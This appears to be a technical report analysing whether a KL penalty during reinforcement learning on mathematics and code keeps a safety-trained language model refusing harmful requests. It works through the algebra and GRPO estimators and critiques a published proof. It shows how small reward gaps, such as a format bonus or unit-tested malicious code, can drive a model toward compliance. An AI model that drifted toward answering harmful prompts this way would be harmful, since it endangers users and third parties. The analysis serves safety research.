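# Why a KL penalty on training prompts does not guarantee safety on other prompts

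## Capability training, the reference model and the KL penalty

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty is a term in a language model's training objective meant to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. It is most familiar from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The penalty matters for safety because developers often run this training, on mathematics or programming problems, on a model that already refuses dangerous requests, and they want it to get better at the problems without refusing less. It is unclear whether the short piece of algebra that seems to prove the penalty achieves both describes the models developers actually train.

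### Prompts, responses and refusals

A language model takes a prompt x and returns a response y. It generates the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of the sampled tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. Here the policy is the model, which assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. The reward r(x, y) is a number that grades response y to prompt x. Textbook reinforcement learning usually involves long chains of actions, each changing the situation for the next. The standard setup for language models is simpler. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each episode consists of one prompt and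 one response, and the reward applies to the response as a whole.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and afterwards it will continue more or less any text. Developers usually begin to turn it into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts and the responses they want, then adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make those responses more probable. The model learns only to imitate these responses during SFT and generates none of its own.

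Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers can do this through SFT, where the model imitates example refusals, or through reinforcement learning. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses a simple form of reinforcement learning. A checker returns 1 if the model's final answer is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and the reward depends on how that result compares with a label that marks the prompt as harmful or harmless. DeepSeek used a more elaborate method for its reasoning model R1. It trained a separate network to grade safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

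When we say a model refuses a request, we mean that most of the responses it might produce are refusals, perhaps 98 in 100, and the rest are answers. The effect of safety training can therefore weaken without disappearing. If the refusal rate falls from 98% to 90%, the model gives five times as many harmful answers.

### Training for mathematics and code

Developers train further because the gains can be very large. Many of these gains came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs code against a set of tests. This removes the need for a human judge or a learned model of human preferences. DeepSeek applied RLVR to a pretrained model with no SFT beforehand, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

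Unlike that model, many others have safety training to lose. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, describe reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. They further trained a model that NVIDIA had already post-trained, using one set of tasks at a time. Training on software engineering raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 63.9% to 70.3%.

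The order of the training stages varies. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) documents NVIDIA's recipe for an earlier model. The recipe starts with RLVR, continues with a separate stage for software engineering, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward reflects human preferences. A developer who uses this order can try to repair behavior in the last stage. Someone who downloads a finished model and trains it on mathematics may have no such stage, and the mathematics problems don't give the model practice at refusing.

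One concern is that capability training will make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, cite earlier work in which task training weakened safety behavior. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can avoid this loss.

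A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of responses, grades them, and compares each grade with the group's average. Training then makes responses that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. DeepSeek's runs used groups of 16 responses. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets a score (its "advantage") of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, the group provides no information about which response to prefer. Mehta and Chen, who use a different algorithm with the same kind of group comparison, drop such groups.

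### Measuring the distance from the reference model

To penalize change, developers need a fixed point to measure from and a way to measure. The fixed point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start, written π_ref. For the question of refusals the case of interest is a reference model that has been through safety training. The measure is the KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

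$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over responses y drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In training, P is the current policy's distribution over responses and Q is the reference model's, both for the same prompt.

A two-outcome case shows what the numbers look like. Take one harmful prompt and sort all responses into refusals and answers. The reference model refuses 98% of the time, and after further training the policy refuses 90% of the time. Then

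$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.90\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.98} + 0.10\,\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} \approx -0.077 + 0.161 = 0.084.$$

The unit is the nat, which only means that the logarithm is the natural one. Almost all the action is in the second term. Answers were rare under the reference model and are now five times as common, and this version of the divergence charges heavily for putting probability where the reference model had put little. (Swap the two distributions and the result is about 0.051. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so calling it a distance, as everybody does, is a little loose.)

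Sorting responses into two bins also discards information, because it counts two refusals with different wording as the same outcome, while the full formula treats them as different responses. Binning cannot raise the divergence, so 0.084 is a lower bound on the divergence over complete responses. The true figure could be much higher. For example, a policy could keep its refusal rate at exactly 98% and still show a large divergence because it had started to phrase its refusals differently.

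### The objective

With those pieces in place, the quantity that training tries to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, and D is the collection of training prompts. The large brackets contain the average reward of the policy's responses to a single prompt, minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model on that prompt. The KL coefficient β (beta) is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence. Raising β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves the optimizer less free to increase reward.

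Everything to come turns on the outer average, the one with x ~ D beneath it. It covers the reward and the penalty alike. Some statements of the objective put it once at the front, as above, where the eye slides over it. The version in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the penalty an average of its own, over the same training prompts:

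$$-\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|q))\big].$$

Here q is the prompt and θ is the model's weights. The two forms are equivalent, but the second shows more clearly that when the penalty is called "divergence from the reference model", this is shorthand for divergence on the training prompts.

In the earlier example, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 90%. If one training prompt in a hundred were harmful, and the rate fell by that much on all of them, the fall would add at least 0.00084 to the average divergence. If no training prompt is harmful, the fall adds exactly zero, and would still add zero if the rate fell to 0%.

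Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the software estimates the KL divergence from samples. In the usual procedure, as Lambert describes it, the current policy generates a response to a training prompt, the policy and the reference model each assign that response a probability, and the difference between the two log-probabilities goes into the estimate. If a prompt never appears in training, there is no response to compare. In the RLVR runs of Elcock and colleagues, for example, the training prompts came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and TACO, a set of programming problems. Their refusal test used 400 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and the penalty had no term for these requests.

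The KL penalty was designed mainly to limit over-optimization of the reward, so leaving other prompts uncovered was not an oversight. In RLHF, the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, which only approximates what people want. A policy optimized too strongly for that reward can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language or confident nonsense that still scores well. The penalty limits this by keeping the policy near a sensible starting point. It is applied on the training prompts because that is where the policy is being optimized for reward.

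### How large β is in practice

The original reason for the penalty is weaker in RLVR, because a program that checks a mathematical answer is much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences. Coefficients have shrunk accordingly. *DeepSeek-R1* gives β = 0.001, and *Euston* (2026), an attempt to train mathematical sycophancy out of an 8-billion-parameter model, uses the same value and describes it as low. Elcock and colleagues used 0.005 in their runs.

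How small is 0.001? Suppose that a harmful prompt did appear among the training prompts, and that the policy went from refusing it 98% of the time to never refusing. On the two-outcome count the divergence would be ln(1/0.02), about 3.9 nats, which at β = 0.001 costs 0.004 in reward. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earns 1. (The comparison is rough, since GRPO rescales rewards within each group and so shifts the exchange rate, and the divergence over full responses could be higher.)

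DeepSeek's runs also loosened the tie to the starting point by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the divergence to zero, and from then on it measures only the change since that replacement. The run for the model without SFT lasted 10,400 steps, long enough for about 25 replacements, so a small divergence at the end would have been a poor measure of how far the policy had moved over the whole run.

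Many developers now leave the penalty out. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this common practice and reports that it allows freer updates, and that the developers saw no over-optimization or unstable training as a result. Mehta and Chen also trained without a KL penalty, in runs from November 2026. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to 0, arguing that the penalty can do harm where the reward is exact. DeepSeek's later advice is less sweeping. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can give better results.

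GRPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by much at once. But clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still move it far from the reference model.

A run with β set to zero has no KL penalty, so any argument that the penalty protects refusals applies only to runs with β above zero. In a favorable case, a developer starts from a model that refuses harmful prompts, trains it on mathematics with β well above zero, and never rewards it for answering a harmful request. When the objective is solved separately for each prompt, the optimal policy matches the reference model wherever the reward does not favor one response over another. According to this argument, the model should keep refusing harmful prompts because nothing rewards a change there.

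## The closed-form optimum and what it says about flat reward

The argument rests on an exact solution of the objective, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Fix one training prompt x, and suppose that training can set the probability of every response to it freely, so long as the probabilities sum to 1. If the same freedom holds at every prompt, the average over prompts is largest when each prompt's own term is largest, so we can maximize the terms one at a time. The term for x is

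$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Both sums weight the responses by π(y|x), so they merge into one. Pulling out −β and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) gives

$$J_x(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities in the denominator don't sum to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

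$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

Substituting Z(x)·π* for the denominator leaves

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Z(x) depends only on the reference model, the reward and β, which are fixed during training. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the single best policy at this prompt, and its score is β log Z(x).

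Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive this well-known result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use it in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) states explicitly that probabilities must sum to 1 for each prompt independently, so each prompt has its own Z(x).

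### What happens when the reward is flat

To get the optimum, start from the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β), and rescale. If every response earns the same reward c, every probability gets the same factor, exp(c/β). Z(x) is then exp(c/β) as well, because the reference probabilities sum to 1, and the two cancel:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(c/\beta)}{\exp(c/\beta)} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x).$$

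The result is the same whether c is 0, 1 or −5, and for any β above zero, however small. Each response keeps its old probability, so neither the refusal rate nor the wording of the refusals changes.

The converse holds as well. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward and get

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

If the optimal policy equals the reference policy, the first term is zero and the reward is β log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the response. So the reference policy is optimal only if the reward is the same for every response it can produce.

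Now for some numbers. Take a mathematics problem that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, correct answers get a factor of exp(2), about 7.39, and wrong ones a factor of 1. The optimal share of correct answers is

$$\frac{0.2\times 7.39}{0.2\times 7.39 + 0.8} \approx 0.65.$$

At β = 0.1 the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the share rises to 99.98%. (Sorting responses into two bins is exact here, unlike in the earlier divergence calculation, because all responses in a bin earn the same reward and keep their relative proportions.)

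The best policy at β = 0.5 gets a third of its answers wrong because raising its accuracy further would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the same kind of 0-or-1 reward and writes the optimal score as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, which is about 0.41 here. The untrained policy scores 0.20. A policy that always answers correctly gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.5 × ln 5, or 0.80, so it scores slightly lower than the untrained policy.

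If the reference model refuses a harmful prompt 98% of the time and the grader returns 0 for every response, both bins get a factor of 1. The optimal refusal rate is therefore 98% whether β is 0.5, 0.1 or 0.001. So a developer could apparently lower β until accuracy on math prompts is nearly perfect without reducing refusals.

### When the reward is almost flat

Graders often score more than correctness. Suppose a grader adds 0.1 when a response follows a required format, such as putting the final answer in a box. If compliant responses to a harmful prompt have the box and refusals don't, compliance earns 0.1 more than refusal, even though nobody meant to reward it.

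At β = 0.1, compliance is weighted by a factor of exp(1), about 2.72, and its optimal share rises from 2% to about 5%. At β = 0.01, the factor is exp(10) and the share rises to 99.8%. At β = 0.005, the value Elcock and colleagues used in their runs, the optimal policy would refuse about once in ten million responses.

The formula depends on the reward gap divided by β, so a small β magnifies small mistakes in the reward just as it magnifies correct answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this point about the diversity of responses. For two responses that start out equally likely, a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better-rewarded one more than 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. They also give the condition under which two responses with different rewards and different starting probabilities end up equal:

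$$r_2 - r_1 = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\big).$$

The two bins start with odds of 98 to 2 in favor of refusal, so by this condition a 0.1 bonus makes compliance and refusal equally likely at β ≈ 0.026. Below that value, the optimal policy complies more often than it refuses. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0039 is enough for even odds.

Stronger safety training raises the bonus needed for even odds only slowly, because the starting probabilities enter through a logarithm. If the reference model refused 99.99% of the time instead of 98%, the bonus needed at β = 0.001 would rise only to 0.0092.

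A format bonus is a mild example of a reward that isn't flat. If a programming task asked for malicious code and was graded by unit tests, a working program would get a reward of 1 and a refusal would get 0. A length penalty would do the opposite and favor short refusals over long answers. The optimum stays unchanged only if the reward is exactly flat.

### What the promise needs

For the algebra to guarantee that a model keeps refusing a harmful prompt, four things have to be true:

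- The prompt is among the training prompts.
- Training can set the policy at that prompt freely, whatever it does at other prompts.
- Training reaches the optimum.
- The reward at that prompt is exactly flat.

The derivation assumes from the first step that the model's output distribution can be set separately for each prompt. Korbak and colleagues note that a model with a given set of weights may be unable to represent the target distribution. Sharing weights between prompts is a large enough problem that this report discusses it separately later. The derivation also requires the prompt to be in the training set, and most capability training does not meet this requirement.

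### A flat reward is different from no reward

The mathematics for a harmful prompt that earns a flat reward differs from the mathematics for one that never appears in training. People often confuse the two cases, because in both it seems that nothing will change if nothing rewards a change.

*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses ρ for the distribution of training prompts. If a prompt has positive probability under ρ and its reward is flat, any departure from the reference policy lowers the score, so the reference policy is the unique optimum at that prompt. If the prompt has probability zero, refusing it 98% of the time, never refusing it, and replying in gibberish all get exactly the same score, so all are optimal there.

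So for a prompt absent from training, "the optimal policy is unchanged" is only a convention. If we set the reward to zero for every response to such a prompt, the formula returns the reference policy. But no grader scored those responses, and no KL penalty was computed on that prompt. The harmful requests in Elcock and colleagues' refusal test were absent from training in this way.

With flat reward, the optimum on harmful prompts is unique if they have any weight in training, however small, but not if they have none. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 is harmful, with flat reward, and β is 0.1. The optimum on those prompts is the reference policy, exactly as it would be if half the training prompts were harmful. But a policy that stopped refusing them entirely would lose only about 0.00004 from its average score, so there is almost no pressure on training to find the optimum, and at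 zero weight there is no pressure at all.

A policy does keep its old behavior on prompts absent from training if it is a table with a separate row of probabilities for each prompt. Training on mathematics then changes only the mathematics rows. The other rows would keep their starting values even with β set to zero, so the penalty isn't needed to preserve them. The separation of the rows, which a neural network lacks, is enough to preserve the refusals.

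### Runs that stop short of the optimum

The formula describes the policy that perfect training would reach. In practice, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, repeated updates from samples only move the policy toward that optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that act over many steps, calls exact sampling from the optimum intractable even with access to the model's weights.

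How far training moves a policy from its reference varies a lot between runs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports reinforcement learning runs on looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In a successful run on grade-school mathematics, the divergence from the reference policy grew from 0.013 to 0.084. Four other runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and their divergence was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Those policies had hardly moved, so we can infer little from their behavior about the optimum of their objective.

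Developers also deliberately stop many runs early. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates one reason with an invented example with one adjustable number. The training reward rises from 0.847 at step 10 to 0.969 at step 60. The true reward, which subtracts a term that the training reward omits, peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. A developer who can measure the true reward should stop at about step 10, well before the training objective stops improving.

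Another reason is to save computation. The procedure in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off a trial when its KL divergence keeps rising too fast, or when its training reward keeps falling or stays at zero.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training for longer than these short runs may not fix the problem, even with a single prompt, a freely adjustable table of response probabilities, exact gradients, and an optional KL penalty. In one case, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, but plain policy-gradient training drives that response's probability down to an exponentially small value before it recovers. The average reward still rises throughout, because probability moves from poor responses to mediocre ones. Once the best response is that rare,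 the gradient toward it almost vanishes, and the number of steps needed to come close to the maximum reward grows exponentially as the allowed gap shrinks.

The penalty doesn't prevent this. If it is weak enough to permit near-maximal reward, it pulls back hard only after the damage is done. If it is strong, the policy stays near the reference model and far from the maximum reward. (The theorem measures the distance from the maximum reward, not from π*, but with a weak penalty the two targets nearly coincide.)

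Huang and colleagues recommend periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did. This makes each stage easier but also changes the final policy. If every stage reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) before normalization. After k stages the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(kr/β), so the effective coefficient is β/k. The 0.1 format bonus, which raised compliance to 5% at β = 0.1, would raise it to 99.8% after ten such stages. With a flat reward, the final policy would still be the original reference policy, however many stages there were.

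Incomplete training has mixed effects on refusals. A policy that starts at the reference model is already at the optimum for a flat-reward prompt. If a stray bonus is pulling the policy away from the reference, stopping early limits the harm. But if something else, such as training on other prompts, has already moved it away, the penalty may be too weak, or training too short, to bring it back.

### Penalties whose gradient belongs to another objective

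Training can also move the policy toward a different optimum from the one in the formula. The KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy itself generates, so changing the weights changes both the probabilities inside the logarithm and how often each response is sampled. Training software usually differentiates its sampled estimate of the divergence automatically, which accounts for the first change but not the second.

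Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, traced this mistake through several open-source projects and through the published pseudocode of GRPO. Its consequences depend on the estimate. The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref) for each sampled response. Its value is right on average, but differentiating it gives ∇log π, and the average of that over the policy's own responses is

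$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x) = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

On average there is no penalty, whatever β is, and only noise remains. A flat-reward training prompt then has no unique optimum, and nothing pulls the policy back to the reference policy on that prompt.

GRPO uses a steadier estimate, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1. The extra part averages to zero and is there to reduce noise. By accident it supplies the entire penalty, since the logarithm's contribution cancels. What it penalizes is the divergence with its arguments swapped, D_KL(π_ref‖π), and the optimum becomes

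$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\lambda(x) - r(x,y)},$$

where λ(x) is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. In small experiments with a table of probabilities, Tang and Munos confirmed that training approached this policy and not π*. A flat reward makes all the denominators equal and still returns the reference. Unequal rewards give different answers from before. At β = 0.1, the format bonus now lifts compliance to 14% instead of 5%.

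GRPO also departs from the stated objective by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose one response in a group of 16 complies with a harmful request and earns a bonus. Its advantage is about +3.9 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.0001. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the stationary policies of this training, ignoring clipping. With two possible answers and very large groups, the result depends on which answer earns more, not on how much more. If the model starts at 2% compliance and β = 0.1, any positive bonus raises compliance to about 99%, or to 90% with groups of two.

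The table applies all three formulas to the earlier examples. It gives the share of correct answers for the mathematics problem and the share of compliant answers for the harmful prompt.

| Prompt and reward | β | Stated KL penalty | Swapped KL penalty | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 20% at start, reward 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 65% | 87% |
| Mathematics, 20% at start, reward 1 | 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% | 99.4% |
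| Harmful, 2% at start, bonus 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 14% | 99% |
| Harmful, 2% at start, bonus 0.1 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Harmful, 2% at start, flat reward | any above 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The bottom row is good news for the promise, since it survives the change of objective. The rows above it are bad news for anyone who hopes that "nearly flat" will do. Under GRPO's normalization a reward gap doesn't have to be large compared with β. It only has to exist, and to show up in the sampled groups. (At 2% compliance, about 72% of groups of 16 contain only refusals and provide no signal, so the drift may begin slowly.)

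Even these formulas treat a response as a single choice, whereas a model generates it token by token. Tang and Munos show that summing a separate penalty for each token omits how early tokens affect the divergence of later ones. Responses sampled from an earlier version of the policy cause further errors. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the weighting that each form of the penalty needs for such responses.

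A developer can fix this by subtracting the simple estimate from each response's reward and treating it as a fixed number, so that the policy-gradient update accounts for the sampling. This gives the correct gradient for fresh samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that differentiating half the squared log-ratio also works, although its value is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a hybrid with the value of GRPO's estimate and the gradient of the squared one.

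The choice affects real models. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with several versions of the penalty. Differentiating the simple estimate made some runs unstable, and where training stayed stable, the 7-billion-parameter model performed much as it did with no penalty. GRPO's version was stable, but putting the simple estimate in the reward did better after 250 steps. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model's average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside its training prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. These tests measured accuracy, not refusals, but they suggest that two runs with the same β and nominal penalty can behave differently on prompts that neither trained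 on.

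## A published proof that safety is preserved, premise by premise

In November 2025, Cho, Song and colleagues from Duke University and Amazon published the fullest statement of the promise that safety is preserved, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They prove that, under two assumptions, RLVR leaves a model's average safety unchanged, and they add a worst-case bound for when the second assumption fails. The algebra is sound, but the problems are what the premises require of a network with shared weights and how little the worst-case bound rules out.

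### Token paths

Cho and colleagues treat a response as the result of two draws. The model first draws a "token path" R from a finite list, then draws a response along that path. We can think of a path as a general approach to the prompt. On a mathematics problem, one path might be to work forward from the givens and another to work backward from the goal. On a harmful prompt, one path might be to refuse at once and another to begin answering and then stop.

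Each response either succeeds or fails at the task, and is either safe or unsafe. The first assumption is that responses following path r have a fixed probability g(r) of succeeding and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe, though both functions can differ from prompt to prompt. As stated, this is true of any single policy. The proof requires the same functions to hold for both the reference policy and the trained one, so training may change how often the model takes each path but not the probability that a response along that path succeeds or is safe.

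The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is then the closed-form optimum again, with paths in place of responses and success rates in place of rewards:

$$p^*(r|x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r|x)\,\exp(g(r)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

### How far safety moves at the optimum

Write w(r) for the factor exp(g(r)/β). The optimum's average safety is the reference policy's average of s·w, divided by its average of w. Splitting the average of the product into a product of averages plus a covariance gives

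$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}.$$

Cho and colleagues take absolute values of both sides and call the result an upper bound. The equality at the end of their appendix is more useful because it also gives the direction of the change.

The formula reproduces the earlier result for a format bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.1. Refusals have s = 1 and w = 1, while compliant responses have s = 0 and w = 2.72. The covariance is about −0.034 and the average of w is about 1.034, so refusals fall by 3.3 points and compliance rises from 2% to about 5%.

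The same equality holds without any paths. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for complete responses and for any behavior that can be scored. They say they are solving an "idealized unparameterized problem" in which each prompt's distribution can be chosen directly.

The second assumption is that s and g are statistically independent, so their covariance is zero and average safety doesn't change. This is more general than the flat-reward result, where w is constant and therefore independent of everything. Here the probabilities of individual paths can change a great deal, as long as successful paths are as safe on average as the others.

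### Do the rates along each path stay fixed?

The evidence for constant success rates comes from Chen, Li and Zou's *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They sorted models' solutions to arithmetic puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics problems into patterns, and found that RLVR moved the models toward the patterns with higher success rates. They measured a pattern's success rate by giving the model the start of a solution that followed the pattern and letting it finish. The rates "sometimes" stayed nearly the same after training, most clearly on the puzzles.

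In a more controlled test, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026, *Select and Improve*) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways to solve arithmetic problems with relabeled numbers, then trained it with GRPO on longer problems. Accuracy rose to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method suited which problem. It also made fewer mistakes after choosing the right method, so the success rate along a path rose too. Developers usually train on hard problems hoping for this kind of improvement.

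Neither experiment measured safety. Cho and colleagues extended the assumption to safety, and that part could fail if, for example, training for longer reasoning changed how often responses that start by weighing a harmful request end in refusal.

The first assumption holds automatically if every complete response counts as its own path, because each path then either always or never succeeds and is either always or never safe. But this changes the optimum. With two equally likely paths that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, and β = 0.1, the better path ends up with 98% of the probability if training can only shift probability between paths. It ends up with only 64% if training can also favor the correct responses within each path. The covariance formula is exact in both cases, as long as it uses the matching weights. So this premise is questionable, but the case for preserved refusals doesn't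 depend on it.

### Independence on harmful prompts

Cho and colleagues justify independence by appealing to well-designed verifiable rewards, such as "reward zero outside the targeted tasks". If every response to a harmful prompt earns zero, then g is zero on every path and independence follows. But in ordinary capability training, nobody samples or grades responses to that prompt, so they have no reward at all rather than a constant reward of zero.

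On mathematics prompts, independence holds because s is effectively constant. Practically every response to an algebra problem is harmless, so s is effectively 1 on every path, and a constant is independent of any other function. The assumption therefore holds on both kinds of prompt, but only because one of the two functions doesn't vary on each kind.

The premise is nontrivial only where success and safety both vary, and there it can fail badly. Suppose the reference model in the earlier example, where unit tests grade malicious code, refuses 98% of the time, writes a working program 1% of the time and writes a broken one 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 0.4% of the time.

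Near-independence between reward and safety doesn't guarantee safety either. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety when the reward is "largely orthogonal" to unsafe paths, but a small β magnifies small departures from independence. For example, three equally likely paths could have success rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, and safety rates of 90%, 99% and 90%. Success and safety are uncorrelated across these paths, and average safety is 93%. But at β = 0.001, the value Cho and colleagues list for their 32-billion-parameter model, essentially all the probability goes to the third path and safety falls to 90%.

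### Where the weights drop out of the proof

The theorem about the optimal policy first assumes a family of policies that contains it. Amazon's copy of *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* more concretely assumes a "parameter space containing the optimal policy", which means that some setting of the network's weights produces that policy exactly.

Chen and colleagues, whose theorem covers one question at a time, write that this "always holds" for language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the opposite case the typical one in practice. Dymetman seems to be right, because the model has to produce the optimum one token at a time. The optimal probability of the next token is

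$$\pi^*(y_t|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,\big|\,x,\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The last factor depends on how likely the reference model is to finish correctly after that token. To match the optimum exactly, a network would have to compute this probability for every possible next token at every step of a solution. On a flat-reward prompt the factor is constant, so the network doesn't need to compute it, but it has to use the same weights for the mathematics prompts.

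If the exact optimum is unattainable, the best attainable policy may not resemble it. Dymetman gives a toy example with five possible responses, three of them correct. The target is the reference policy restricted to correct responses, which the optimum approaches as β shrinks. Dymetman compares two candidate policies with this target. The first is correct 93% of the time, and its probability for any event is within 0.07 of the target's. The second is correct 98% of the time, but its probability for some event differs from the target's by 0.54. For small enough β, the second scores higher on the objective. The covariance formula describes only the exact optimum, so it can't be used to calculate the safety of either candidate.

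Suppose, though, that some setting of the weights does produce the optimum. The appendix proof starts with an objective that depends on the weights θ and is averaged over prompts x drawn from the training distribution D. It then replaces the network with a freely chosen distribution q for a single prompt, on the grounds that the KL term is an average over prompts and so the maximization "separates over each x". Neither θ nor D appears in the proof after this step.

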